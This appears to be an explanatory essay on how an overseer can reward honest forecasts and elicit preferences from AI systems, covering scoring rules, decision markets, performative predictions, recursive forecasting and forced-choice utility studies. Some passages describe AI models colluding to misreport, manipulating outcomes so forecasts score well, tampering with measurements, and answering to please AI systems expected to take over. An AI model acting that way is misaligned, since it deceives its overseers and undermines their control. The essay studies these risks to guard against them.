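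All of these methods need at least two independent answers for the same case. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome happens only once, and the same is true of most events an overseer worries about. Asking two experts doesn't solve this, because their answers show how much opinions vary, not how much the outcome would. An overseer can still ask a forecaster about hypothetical repetitions but can't score the answer.

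### Why ranges are hard to reward

The forecaster in the filter example had definite probabilities for the two possible failure rates. Another forecaster might say only that the rate is between 0.1% and 5%, and have no view about which values in that range are more likely. Philosophers and statisticians call such beliefs *imprecise probabilities*. An overseer who accepts ranges as answers needs a way to reward forecasters for reporting them honestly.

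*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) showed that no real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for forecasts that give a range of probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a starker version. If an honest report must do at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's range, the score must be constant.

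The reason is simple for a yes-or-no event. The range of a forecaster who knows nothing is 0% to 100%, which includes both certainties. So the report "0% to 100%" must score at least as well as any other report, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who believes exactly 70% must expect to do at least as well by reporting 70% as by reporting "0% to 100%". Since "0% to 100%" never scores worse, the two reports must always score the same. The same argument applies to every report except a claim of certainty, which can still score worse when it proves wrong. An overseer who uses such a rule therefore rewards a well-researched forecast no more than a report of "0% to 100%".

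In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler respond by weakening the requirement that people judge their own beliefs strictly better than every alternative. They require only that no alternative look better. This removes the contradiction for a philosopher measuring the accuracy of beliefs, but it is less useful to an overseer, because a forecaster who is indifferent between an honest report and another has no reason to choose the honest one.

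Singh and colleagues propose that the overseer tell the forecaster how it will use the range. Suppose the overseer announces that it will act on the midpoint and reward the forecaster according to the result. A forecaster whose range is 50% to 70% can then reason about 60%. But it gets the same reward for reporting "60%", so the overseer may never learn the range. To solve this, they propose that the overseer announce only how it will choose a point, then choose one at random after the forecaster has reported.

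If the score is quadratic and the overseer is equally likely to draw any point between the two ends of the range, an honest report of 50% to 70% has no avoidable penalty. Reporting "60%" adds an average penalty of 0.0033, because the overseer compares it with points up to 10 percentage points away. The rule is therefore strictly proper, but only if the forecaster judges its own range by whichever point the overseer draws. A forecaster who privately settles on 60% regardless of the draw does best by reporting "60%".

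### Forecasters who share information

When an overseer combines several forecasts, it also needs to know how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) studies this for experts who each report the expected value of some quantity. It measures error as the share of the experts' combined information that the final forecast misses, from 0 if the forecast is as good as if the experts had pooled everything to 1 if it is no better than a guess made without them. Neyman and Roughgarden had shown earlier that, under the mild condition that each expert's information is worth less when the others' is available, the lowest error the overseer can guarantee with n experts is 1 − 1/n, which it can achieve by following one expert chosen at random.

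To see why the reports say so little, suppose the quantity is the sum of three independent signals, each of which is zero on average. The first expert sees a private signal of 1, the second sees a private signal of −2, and both see a shared signal of 3. Each expert adds up what it sees, so they report 4 and 1. The true total is 2, but the same reports fit many other totals:

| | Nothing shared | Shared signal of 3 | Shared signal of 4 |
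|---|---|---|---|
| First expert's private signal | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second expert's private signal | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Reports | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| First expert's prediction of the second's report | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| True total | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Adding the reports counts the shared signal twice, and averaging them gives each private signal only half its weight. The overseer can correct for this by asking the first expert to predict the second's report. The first expert knows the shared signal and expects the second's private signal to be zero, so it answers 3, which is the shared signal. Subtracting this from the sum of the reports counts every signal once and gives 4 + 1 − 3 = 2.

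When 100 experts share one signal and all signals are normally distributed with equal variance, even the best formula for combining their reports has an error of 96%. One additional question reduces the error to zero.

### How many questions, and how difficult

Any group of experts may share a signal that nobody else sees, so thirty experts could have 1,073,741,823 separate signals. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the overseer still needs only one question per expert. It asks the first expert for an estimate, then asks each later expert what it would add to the sum of the earlier answers. In the example, the second expert expects the total to be 1 and the first expert's answer to be 3, so it would add −2. The sum is again 4 − 2 = 2. This works because each signal enters the sum only once, through the earliest expert who saw it.

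The later questions are difficult, though. The thirtieth expert has to work out what the other twenty-nine would answer. Frongillo and colleagues therefore measure the complexity of a set of questions in three ways:

- *Query complexity* is the number of questions.
- *Order complexity* is the length of the longest chain of reasoning. Predicting the total has order 1, predicting someone's prediction of it has order 2, and so on.
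- *Agent complexity* is the largest number of experts whose beliefs matter for any one question, including the expert who answers.

Asking one expert to predict the sum of everyone else's reports involves many experts, but it has a lower order than asking what Anne thinks Bob thinks Anne thinks, which involves only two.

With n experts and only d questions, the best error the overseer can guarantee is 1 − d/n. It achieves this by choosing d experts at random and asking each what it would add. It can't guarantee a lower error because, in the worst case, all the information is private and d questions can reach only d experts. In that case, an overseer with ten questions and thirty experts misses two thirds of the information. Each additional question reduces the guaranteed error by 1/n.

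Suppose instead that the overseer can ask any number of questions, but limits both order and agent complexity to d. Frongillo and colleagues studied *linear* rules, in which the experts predict weighted sums and the overseer adds up their answers with weights. With many experts, the error stays close to 1 if d is much smaller than √n and approaches 0 if d is much larger. For 100 experts, where √n is 10, their formula gives these upper limits:

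| Largest order and number of experts per question | Error at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

Limiting each question to ten experts takes about 19 trillion questions, because the rule uses one for every group of up to ten. The sequence of "what would you add?" questions needs only 100, but the last one involves every expert. The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear rules, which might do better than the results in the table.

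These guarantees are for the worst case, and asking other questions can help in easier cases. Suppose two experts' private signals have variances of 9 and 1, and the overseer knows that their shared signal has a variance of 1. The formula that is safest in the worst case weights both reports by 2/3 and has an error of 11%. If the overseer also asks how uncertain each expert still is about the total, it can work out the private variances and change the weights to about 0.95 and 0.53, which reduces the error to 4%.

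### What the additional questions assume

The experts must know how the signals are distributed and agree about it, though the overseer doesn't need to know. In the example, the first expert has to know which of its signals the second has also seen. If it wrongly believes that the second has seen all of them, it predicts a report of 4, and the overseer calculates a total of 1. Any error in the prediction produces an equal error in the total. An overseer who gives AI forecasters their documents could tell each one what the others received. The forecasters would still have to reason correctly about one another, and the AI traders in Galanis's hardest markets mostly failed to do that.

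The signals must also be independent. Suppose the second expert's private signal is, on average, half of the first's. The first expert then predicts 3.5, and the calculated total is 1.5. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that their results seem to depend heavily on independence, and they leave correlated signals to future work.

These questions also don't help if the experts' information combines in some way other than addition. In the Iowa market, each trader would put the candidate's chance at 50% and predict that the other would say 50%. If asked what it would add, the second trader would answer zero. The overseer would have to ask about the caucus itself, just as the market needed a second contract to become separable.

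The payments reward honesty if each expert acts alone. The overseer scores answers to the simplest questions against the actual outcome, answers to the next questions against those answers, and so on. If the first set of answers is honest, honesty is the best policy for the second, and Frongillo and colleagues conclude that honest reporting is the only equilibrium. But experts who cooperate can still gain by misreporting. Suppose each signal has a variance of 1, and the second expert counts only half of its private signal. Its own expected penalty rises by 0.25, while the first expert's penalty for predicting its report falls by 0.75. Two copies of the same AI model that care about their combined score would therefore gain. In the example, the second expert would report 2 instead of 1, and the overseer would calculate a total of 3.

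Quadratic payments are also designed for experts who care only about their average payment. A forecaster who is unsure of the outcome and cares only about the worst possible payment always reports 50%, because that limits the penalty to 0.25. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) proves that no scoring rule can fully avoid this problem. If a scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is proper for every degree of risk aversion, it either pays the same for every report strictly between 0% and 100% or reveals only whether the forecaster's probability is above or below 50%.

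## Forecasts about choices and about the distant future

An overseer can reward a forecast for its accuracy only if the outcome becomes known. Many questions that matter for decisions are hard or impossible to score this way. Nobody observes what would have happened if a company had made a different choice. A published forecast can change the outcome that determines its score. Some outcomes arrive years after the last reward that could influence the forecaster.

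### What an action causes and what goes with it

Suppose half the storms that hit a certain coast are severe. Officials learn each storm's severity shortly before it arrives and evacuate the coast only if the storm is severe.

| | Severe storm | Mild storm |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with evacuation | 10 | 0 |
| Deaths without evacuation | 100 | 0 |

Before anyone knows the severity, an overseer opens two bets on the number of deaths, one conditional on the officials evacuating and one on their not evacuating. Traders get their money back if a bet's condition isn't met. Well-informed traders will forecast 10 deaths with evacuation and 0 without. But always evacuating would lead to an average of 5 deaths per storm and never evacuating would lead to 50, so always evacuating would save an average of 45 lives per storm. An overseer who read the difference between the two forecasts as the effect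 of evacuating would wrongly conclude that it kills ten people.

Both conditional forecasts are correct. The officials evacuate only in severe storms, so an evacuation is evidence of a severe storm, and the forecast of 10 reflects that. Statisticians write E(deaths | evacuation) for the number of deaths we should expect after *learning* that the officials evacuated, which is 10. They write E(deaths | do(evacuation)) for the number we should expect if someone *makes* them evacuate regardless of the storm's severity, which is 5.

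These bets can't distinguish forecasters who disagree completely about evacuation. One may believe the table. Another may think ten people die in a severe storm with or without evacuation. A third may think the storms are harmless and all ten deaths are traffic accidents during the evacuation. All three forecast 10 and 0, and they will keep scoring equally well as long as the officials follow the same rule. A bet on deaths in a severe storm *without* evacuation would distinguish them, but that bet is always void.

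### Markets that choose policies

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *futarchy*, a form of government in which voters choose goals and conditional markets determine policies. In 2015, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* objected that such markets measure correlations. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight revived the argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, using an example about two coins.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% likely) or always lands tails. Traders bet on both, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and a contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads. Bets on the other coin are void. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B if they expect someone to find out which kind it is before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands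 tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

A user of the forecasting site Manifold ran this market and promised to reveal coin B's type a day before the close. If a contract on B is worth x, then x = 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × x, which gives x = $1. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the actual price rose to about 90%.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replied that the bias appears only when traders set prices first, new information arrives next and the decision comes last. In the Manifold market, the prices were right by the time of the decision. He accepts that this won't always happen. Suppose that each day the organiser is equally likely to close the market without warning or to reveal coin B's type. While the type is secret, a contract on B is worth

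x = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41x),

or about $0.74. If the market closes first, the organiser flips the wrong coin. Hanson would avoid this by holding a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. He would also have decision-makers reveal what they know or trade on it themselves. In the storm example, the officials would announce the severity before betting began.

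Dynomight doubts that this is enough, because the market's choice can itself be informative. Suppose a trader thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of heads, and bets count only if the final price is above $0.50. The trader should pay more than $0.40, since the bet will mostly count when other traders have evidence that the coin favours heads. A reader replied that this reasoning fails when the trader's own bid could make the bets count, because they could then count without that evidence. A market might therefore misprice the options it rejects and still choose the best one. Neither side has proved what happens in general.

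The standard way to separate causes from correlations is to randomise. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise adopt. If the officials cancelled 5% of evacuations at random, the forecast for storms without evacuation would rise only from 0 deaths to 4.8, because most of those storms would still be mild. That is below the forecast of 10 with evacuation, so evacuating would still look harmful. The overseer would need a bet that counts only when an evacuation is randomly cancelled, for which the right forecast is 100. These cancellations would cause an average of 2.25 extra deaths per storm.

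Such a bet would also be void in 39 storms out of 40. The Manifold article points out that traders have little reason to correct a conditional price if the bet will probably be void and their money could earn interest elsewhere. Projects that let markets make their decisions also face deliberate manipulation. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to raise the price for "pass" above the price for "fail" without creating matching value, and concludes that such systems still need human reviewers.

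### Paying an expert whose forecast affects the decision

Voiding bets can reward dishonesty even if everyone has the same information. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%.

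If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for B was already right and the bet on A is void. But if the expert pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert earns an expected 0.01 under the quadratic score for correcting A's forecast by ten percentage points.

Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can make honesty each expert's best policy in such a market if the manager always chooses the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that for honesty to be best, the manager must give every option some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, two experts who disagree only about an option the manager will never choose expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can lead each to report their own belief. Dynomight uses the same idea to prove that changing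 the payouts can't fix a conditional market.

If every option has some chance of being chosen, the manager can divide each score by the chosen option's probability. Suppose the favourite gets the job 99% of the time and the other developer 1% of the time. If A is the favourite, the expected reward for correcting A's forecast is 0.99 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.01. If B is the favourite, it is 0.01 × 0.01/0.01 = 0.01. The expert therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used rules of this kind in simulations to train agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision.

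But a 1% chance multiplies some payments by 100, and a 0.1% chance multiplies them by 1,000. The closer the manager gets to always choosing the best option, the more money it must be able to pay. An overseer also can't randomise if one of the options might be catastrophic.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask a single expert to recommend an action and forecast its result. If only the accuracy of that forecast were scored, the expert could score higher by recommending a worse action. If the best action leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25 under their version of the quadratic rule. An honest forecast for an action that is certain to fail scores 1, so the expert would recommend that action.

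Their solution is to sell the expert shares in the project. Suppose an expert who reports an expected value of r gets r shares for a total price of r²/2, and each share pays the project's actual value. If the recommended action is worth m on average, the expert's expected profit is

rm − r²/2,

which is highest when r = m. If the best action is worth 6, recommending it and reporting 6 brings an expected profit of 18. Recommending an action worth 4 brings at most 8. If several experts take part, none of them may bet against the project, since they would then profit from bad advice.

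With this solution, the overseer learns only the recommended action and its expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no scoring rule can also reward honesty about the variance, or about the probability of a particular outcome, without sometimes rewarding bad recommendations. Suppose two plans are each worth 6 on average, but one has a 1% chance of ruin. The expert has no incentive to reveal which one. The overseer can give ruin more weight when it calculates value, but then it has to decide in advance how bad ruin would be.

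*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another approach, rewarding two or more forecasters for outperforming each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. The overseer then takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any of them. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision towards an action that is easy to predict if its rival can predict that action equally well. In every equilibrium, the overseer chooses the best action. But the score still doesn't depend on forecasts for actions not taken, so a forecaster can misreport them without penalty as long as the choice stays the same.

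### Forecasts that change the outcome

Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it influences its own outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. A high forecast frightens readers into withdrawing their money, which makes a run more likely. If the newspaper publishes a probability r, the actual probability becomes

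f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

A *fixed point* is a forecast that is accurate once the newspaper publishes it, so that f(r) = r. This example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows what happens under the quadratic penalty.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
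| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a bank run is certain. The expected penalty is still p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where p is the actual probability, but p now depends on the report r. The forecaster can reduce the first term by making the outcome more predictable, and this reduction outweighs a small error in the second. Its record would also look good, since its forecasts of 100% would come true about 95% of the time, but the record alone wouldn't show that the forecasts had caused most of the runs.

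Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, there are cases with a single fixed point in which another report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the best report is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, an overseer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can design a rule that makes the error as small as the overseer likes. This is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a class of rules that avoids it in his model.

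Another approach is to train the forecaster on past outcomes as if its forecasts had not influenced them. If each new forecast matches the frequency the previous one produced, training stops only at a fixed point. This removes the reward for announcing 100%, but the result can still be either a safe bank or a failing one. In the bank example, training ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%.

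Sometimes no correct forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In the simplest version, distancing always prevents the cases, and they always occur without it. Any forecast above 50% then makes the true chance 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%.

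The forecaster can still correctly say "many cases without distancing, few with it", because that remains true whatever the officials do, if the forecast affects the outcome only through their decision. But the overseer then faces the evacuation problem again, because it observes the result of only one of the two policies.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail here, and that penalising an unbiased estimate of the forecast's error would solve the problem. For a yes-or-no event, the overseer could use (r − y₁)(r − y₂), where r is the forecast probability and y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes that follow that same forecast. The average of this penalty is (r − p)², where p is the event's true probability given the forecast, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. No estimate based on a single outcome has this property,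 and an overseer who asks whether a particular bank will fail sees only one outcome.

Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how performative forecasts could affect AI development. In its scenario, several AI companies ask a forecaster whether their competitors will stay cautious for the next six months. The forecaster answers that most will speed up. Each company then decides it can't risk slowing down alone, and the forecast comes true largely because the companies read it.

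### Predicting the next prediction

Arun's proposal concerns outcomes that arrive too late to determine a model's reward. Suppose developers can reward a model only within about a month of its answer. They can score one-month forecasts against the truth, but for three-month forecasts they have to rely on a grader's immediate opinion. A model that cares only about reward it will receive soon has a reason to make its one-month forecasts accurate, but only to impress the grader with its three-month forecasts. It may be capable of much better long-term forecasts than it gives.

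The proposal replaces the long forecast with a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November:

- On 7 August, the model predicts the answer it will give on 7 September.
- On 7 September, it predicts the forecast it will give on 7 October. The developers use this answer to score the one from August.
- On 7 October, it forecasts the election, and the developers use this forecast to score the September answer.
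- On 7 November, they score the October forecast against the result.

To see why this could work, start at the end. Let Y be 1 if a certain candidate wins and 0 otherwise. Since a quadratic penalty elicits the mean, the October model should report the probability of a win given what it knows, and the September model should report the average of the October forecasts it considers possible. The law of iterated expectations states that

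E[E(Y | October knowledge) | September knowledge] = E(Y | September knowledge),

as long as the October model still knows everything the September model knew. For example, suppose the September model thinks a debate is equally likely to raise the October forecast to 80% or lower it to 40%. Its best answer is 60%, which is also the probability it gives to a win. The same argument applies to August, so each model in the chain does best to forecast the election honestly. *Temporal difference learning*, a standard method for training AI systems, similarly moves each estimate towards the next one. Arun's aim is to draw out forecasting ability that the model already has, and the argument has not yet been tested in an experiment.

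The wrong scoring rule can make the chain understate a risk. Suppose there is a 99% chance that next month's forecast of a disaster will be 0.1%, and a 1% chance that a warning sign will raise it to 50%. The correct forecast today is the average, about 0.6%. But a penalty equal to the distance between today's forecast and next month's elicits the median, so it would reward an answer of 0.1%, about a sixth of the correct forecast.

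The chain also loses any information that a later model doesn't receive. Suppose the August model was given a confidential report that puts the candidate's chances at 90%, but the later models won't receive it and will forecast 60%. The August model then scores best by forecasting 60%. Developers can prevent this by giving the later models every document the earlier ones received.

Errors at the end of the chain can spread to earlier models without lowering their scores. If the October model overestimates the candidate's chances by 20 percentage points, the August and September models score best by predicting that mistake. Only the election result can penalize the October model's error, and one result is weak evidence about a probability. Arun notes that without a final comparison with the truth, the models could give arbitrary answers and score perfectly by agreeing with one another.

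A bias that enters at every step accumulates. If a model's preference for optimistic answers adds two percentage points each time, a chain of twelve monthly forecasts ends up 24 points too high. Arun calculates that such a bias grows linearly under the quadratic score but can grow exponentially under the logarithmic one. Each comparison between neighbouring forecasts reveals part of the bias, so training can correct it. But if honest forecasts typically move by ten points a month, it takes about 100 comparisons for a two-point bias to reach even twice its standard error.

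Arun concedes several other limits. The model has to believe the developers will score it as promised. The method doesn't help with a model that cares about something other than reward, such as pleasing the user. Forecasts become less reliable if developers train another AI system to make them look good, because that system may learn to tamper with the measurements. Models at different steps might also learn to collude.

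The developers must also control the rewards until the final step, so the method is unsuitable for forecasting whether AI systems will take over. A model that expected a takeover could expect the AI systems then in charge to set the last reward, and so would have a reason to give whatever answer those systems would reward. Arun suggests asking instead about measurable warning signs that would appear well before a takeover, such as safeguards beginning to fail.

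## Asking an AI to choose between two options

No later event can prove an AI system's stated preference wrong, whereas even a forecast about the distant future can eventually be checked against the outcome. If a system answers that it would rather save one painting than another, the overseer can only compare that answer with the system's other answers and with what it does.

Researchers usually collect preferences through forced choice, in which they offer a model two options and accept only "the first" or "the second" as an answer. Developers also use comparisons to train models, but the aim here is to find out what a model itself prefers.

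### From choices to a scale of utility

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to some AI systems. They showed pairs of these events to 23 language models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with only "A" or "B".

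The 500 events form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, mostly choosing pairs of events that seemed close in value or that they had compared less often. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, for a total of 179,300 answers per model.

They then fitted a *random utility model*, which assumes that the value of an event varies a little each time the AI considers it. The utility of event x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the AI chooses whichever event has the higher utility at that moment. The chance that it chooses x over y is

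P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the AI chooses x with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. A program adjusts the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

Preferences fit on a single scale only if they are complete and transitive. They are *complete* if, for any two options, the AI either prefers one or is indifferent. They are *transitive* if, whenever the AI prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. To see how closely a model meets these conditions, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a scale to some of its choices and used it to predict the model's choices on new pairs. They compared the results with those of a program that answered at random.

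| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for new pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers that went to the more popular option | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Chance that three events form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) | about 2.5% | about 33% |

The share for random answers is above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly ten to ten.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, made more predictable choices (correlation 0.76). The largest models' preferences formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. In large models, a simple statistical tool could predict the utilities from internal activity almost as well as the fitted scale did. Mazeika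 and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

Some of these values are disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. This is a good argument for forced choice, which can expose a bias that direct questions would miss.

Such an exchange rate can be large even when the bias is mild, though, if the model hardly responds to the number of lives. The researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a·ln N + b to the utility of N lives from each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With a = 0.2 and d = 0.46, the rate is ten to one. But with the variances from the earlier example, the model would choose the favoured country only 68% of the time when the numbers of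 lives were equal.

### When the format changes the answer

If a model's answers express values, they shouldn't depend on how the question is laid out. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked models about cultural values and varied details that don't affect the meaning, such as whether the answer scale ran upwards or downwards. These changes often moved the answers by more than human cultures differ from one another. Layout also affected models' judgements when they compared and rated versions of a cover letter.

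*Utility Engineering* contains evidence on the other side. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typos, different phrasings, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B", and after long stretches of unrelated software code. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations.

Both results can be true, because Khan and colleagues measured shifts in answers to particular questions, while a fitted utility averages over many answers and both orders of the options. A correlation across many events also depends mostly on large differences, such as that between receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model's broad ranking could stay the same while its answers to close comparisons changed with the layout. An overseer who wants to know whether a model prefers human welfare to its own survival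 can rely on such a ranking only if the gap between the two is wide. All of Mazeika and colleagues' variations also forced a choice, so they can't show how the model would answer if it could decline.

The order of the options affects some answers. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't let them declare a tie. If we average over both orders, a model that always answers "A" has chosen each option half the time, which counts as a tie. Treating these cases as ties improved the fitted scale's predictions of the choices of a wide range of models, which supports their interpretation.

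### Letting a model decline to choose

A more direct way to find out whether a model has no preference is to allow "no preference" as an answer. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 language models in *Mind the Gap*. They compared *stated* preferences, which a model expresses about values in the abstract, with *revealed* preferences, which it shows by choosing an action in a particular situation. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which Chiu and colleagues had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

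Mahajan and colleagues elicited stated preferences by asking models which of two values should take priority when they conflict. They covered all 240 ordered pairs of values in five wordings. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 of Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas, each with two actions to choose from. Choosing to report a lie, for example, might count as a win for truthfulness, while choosing to let it stand to save a life would count as a win for protection and care. They ranked the values by these wins and losses using the Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players. These "revealed" preferences are still answers to written scenarios, and a model might act differently in a real situation.

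In the forced-choice version, the model had to pick one of the two values or actions. The expanded version also let it answer "equal preference" or "depends", with "depends" also covering "cannot decide".

On the stated questions, models chose the new neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, so even the most decisive model declined to rank the two values almost half the time. A forced-choice test would have recorded a definite preference in every case. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly chose an action, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models almost never did.

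The researchers measured agreement between the stated and revealed rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. They also tested whether agreement was higher in more capable models, using the 16 models with scores on a general capability index.

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between rankings | Correlation of agreement with capability |
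|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.2 (p = 0.47) |
| Expanded | Forced | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

For 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about six places. At 0.7, they differ by three to four. An overseer could conclude that Llama's choices largely follow its stated values, or that they hardly do, depending only on whether the questions about its values allowed a neutral answer.

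### What happens to the neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues left every neutral answer out of the rankings because including them would have produced too many ties. The correlation of 0.7 therefore measures how well Llama's choices in the dilemmas match its non-neutral answers to the comparisons.

The most likely explanation for the increase is still that many of the forced answers were close to arbitrary. If all of them had reflected real priorities, removing some should not have improved the match so much. But offering more options may also change which definite answers a model gives. Mahajan and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found that models moved from "protective" towards "personal" values when they no longer had to choose between two options.

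The fall to zero is harder to interpret. Five wordings of 240 questions produce 1,200 answers. If 95% of them are neutral, only 60 definite answers remain for 120 pairs of values. A value that wins its only definite comparison has a win rate of 100% and goes to the top of the ranking. The low correlations may therefore reflect a shortage of data more than a conflict between what models say and what they choose. Mahajan and colleagues agree that the remaining answers are a weak signal.

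A model that answered "depends" to everything would be perfectly consistent, but it would have no ranking to compare. The researchers excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers. The expanded questions collect neutral answers, but the ranking discards them. One way to keep them would be to measure how often a model is neutral about the same two values in both parts of the test.

"Depends" also doesn't always mean that a model lacks a preference. A model might firmly put privacy first for medical records and convenience first for restaurant bookings, in which case the abstract question is too vague to have a single answer. Or it may have learned to avoid taking sides. A strongly biased model could answer "equal preference" every time, so expanded choice can hide a bias too. Asking the question both with and without neutral answers would help. If a model picks a neutral answer when one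 is offered, but favours the same option in both orders and every wording when forced to choose, it probably does have a preference.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as strict instructions before the dilemmas. This rarely brought a model's choices closer to its ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. Liu and colleagues improved alignment by about 23% with lists of three values, but by only 4% with lists of six.

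### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It is *indifferent* if it considers them equally good. It has a *preferential gap* if it ranks neither above the other but doesn't consider them equal. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music, and still be unable to if the law career paid an extra $100 a year. If they had considered the two careers exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made them prefer law.

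A forced choice between the original two options can't distinguish an agent that is indifferent between them from one that has a gap in its preferences. Either agent may choose at random or always answer "A", and averaging over both orders of the options gives 50% in each case. Adding "no preference" as an answer doesn't help, because both agents could truthfully give it.

The *sweetening test* separates them by asking about a third option. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define a sweetening of an option as anything the agent prefers to it. The test has three steps:

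1. Find two options, X and Y, between which the agent has no preference.
2. Improve X slightly, and confirm that the agent always chooses the improved version over X.
3. Offer the improved version against Y.

An indifferent agent will now always choose the improved version. An agent that still sometimes chooses Y has a preferential gap. Each step uses ordinary forced choices, so an overseer needs to ask an additional question but doesn't need to allow a new kind of answer.

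The improvement has to be small, because a large one can outweigh a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They present this as evidence of indifference at $3,000, but a model with a gap between, say, $2,000 and $5,000 would have given the same answers. Offering $3,100 would be a better test.

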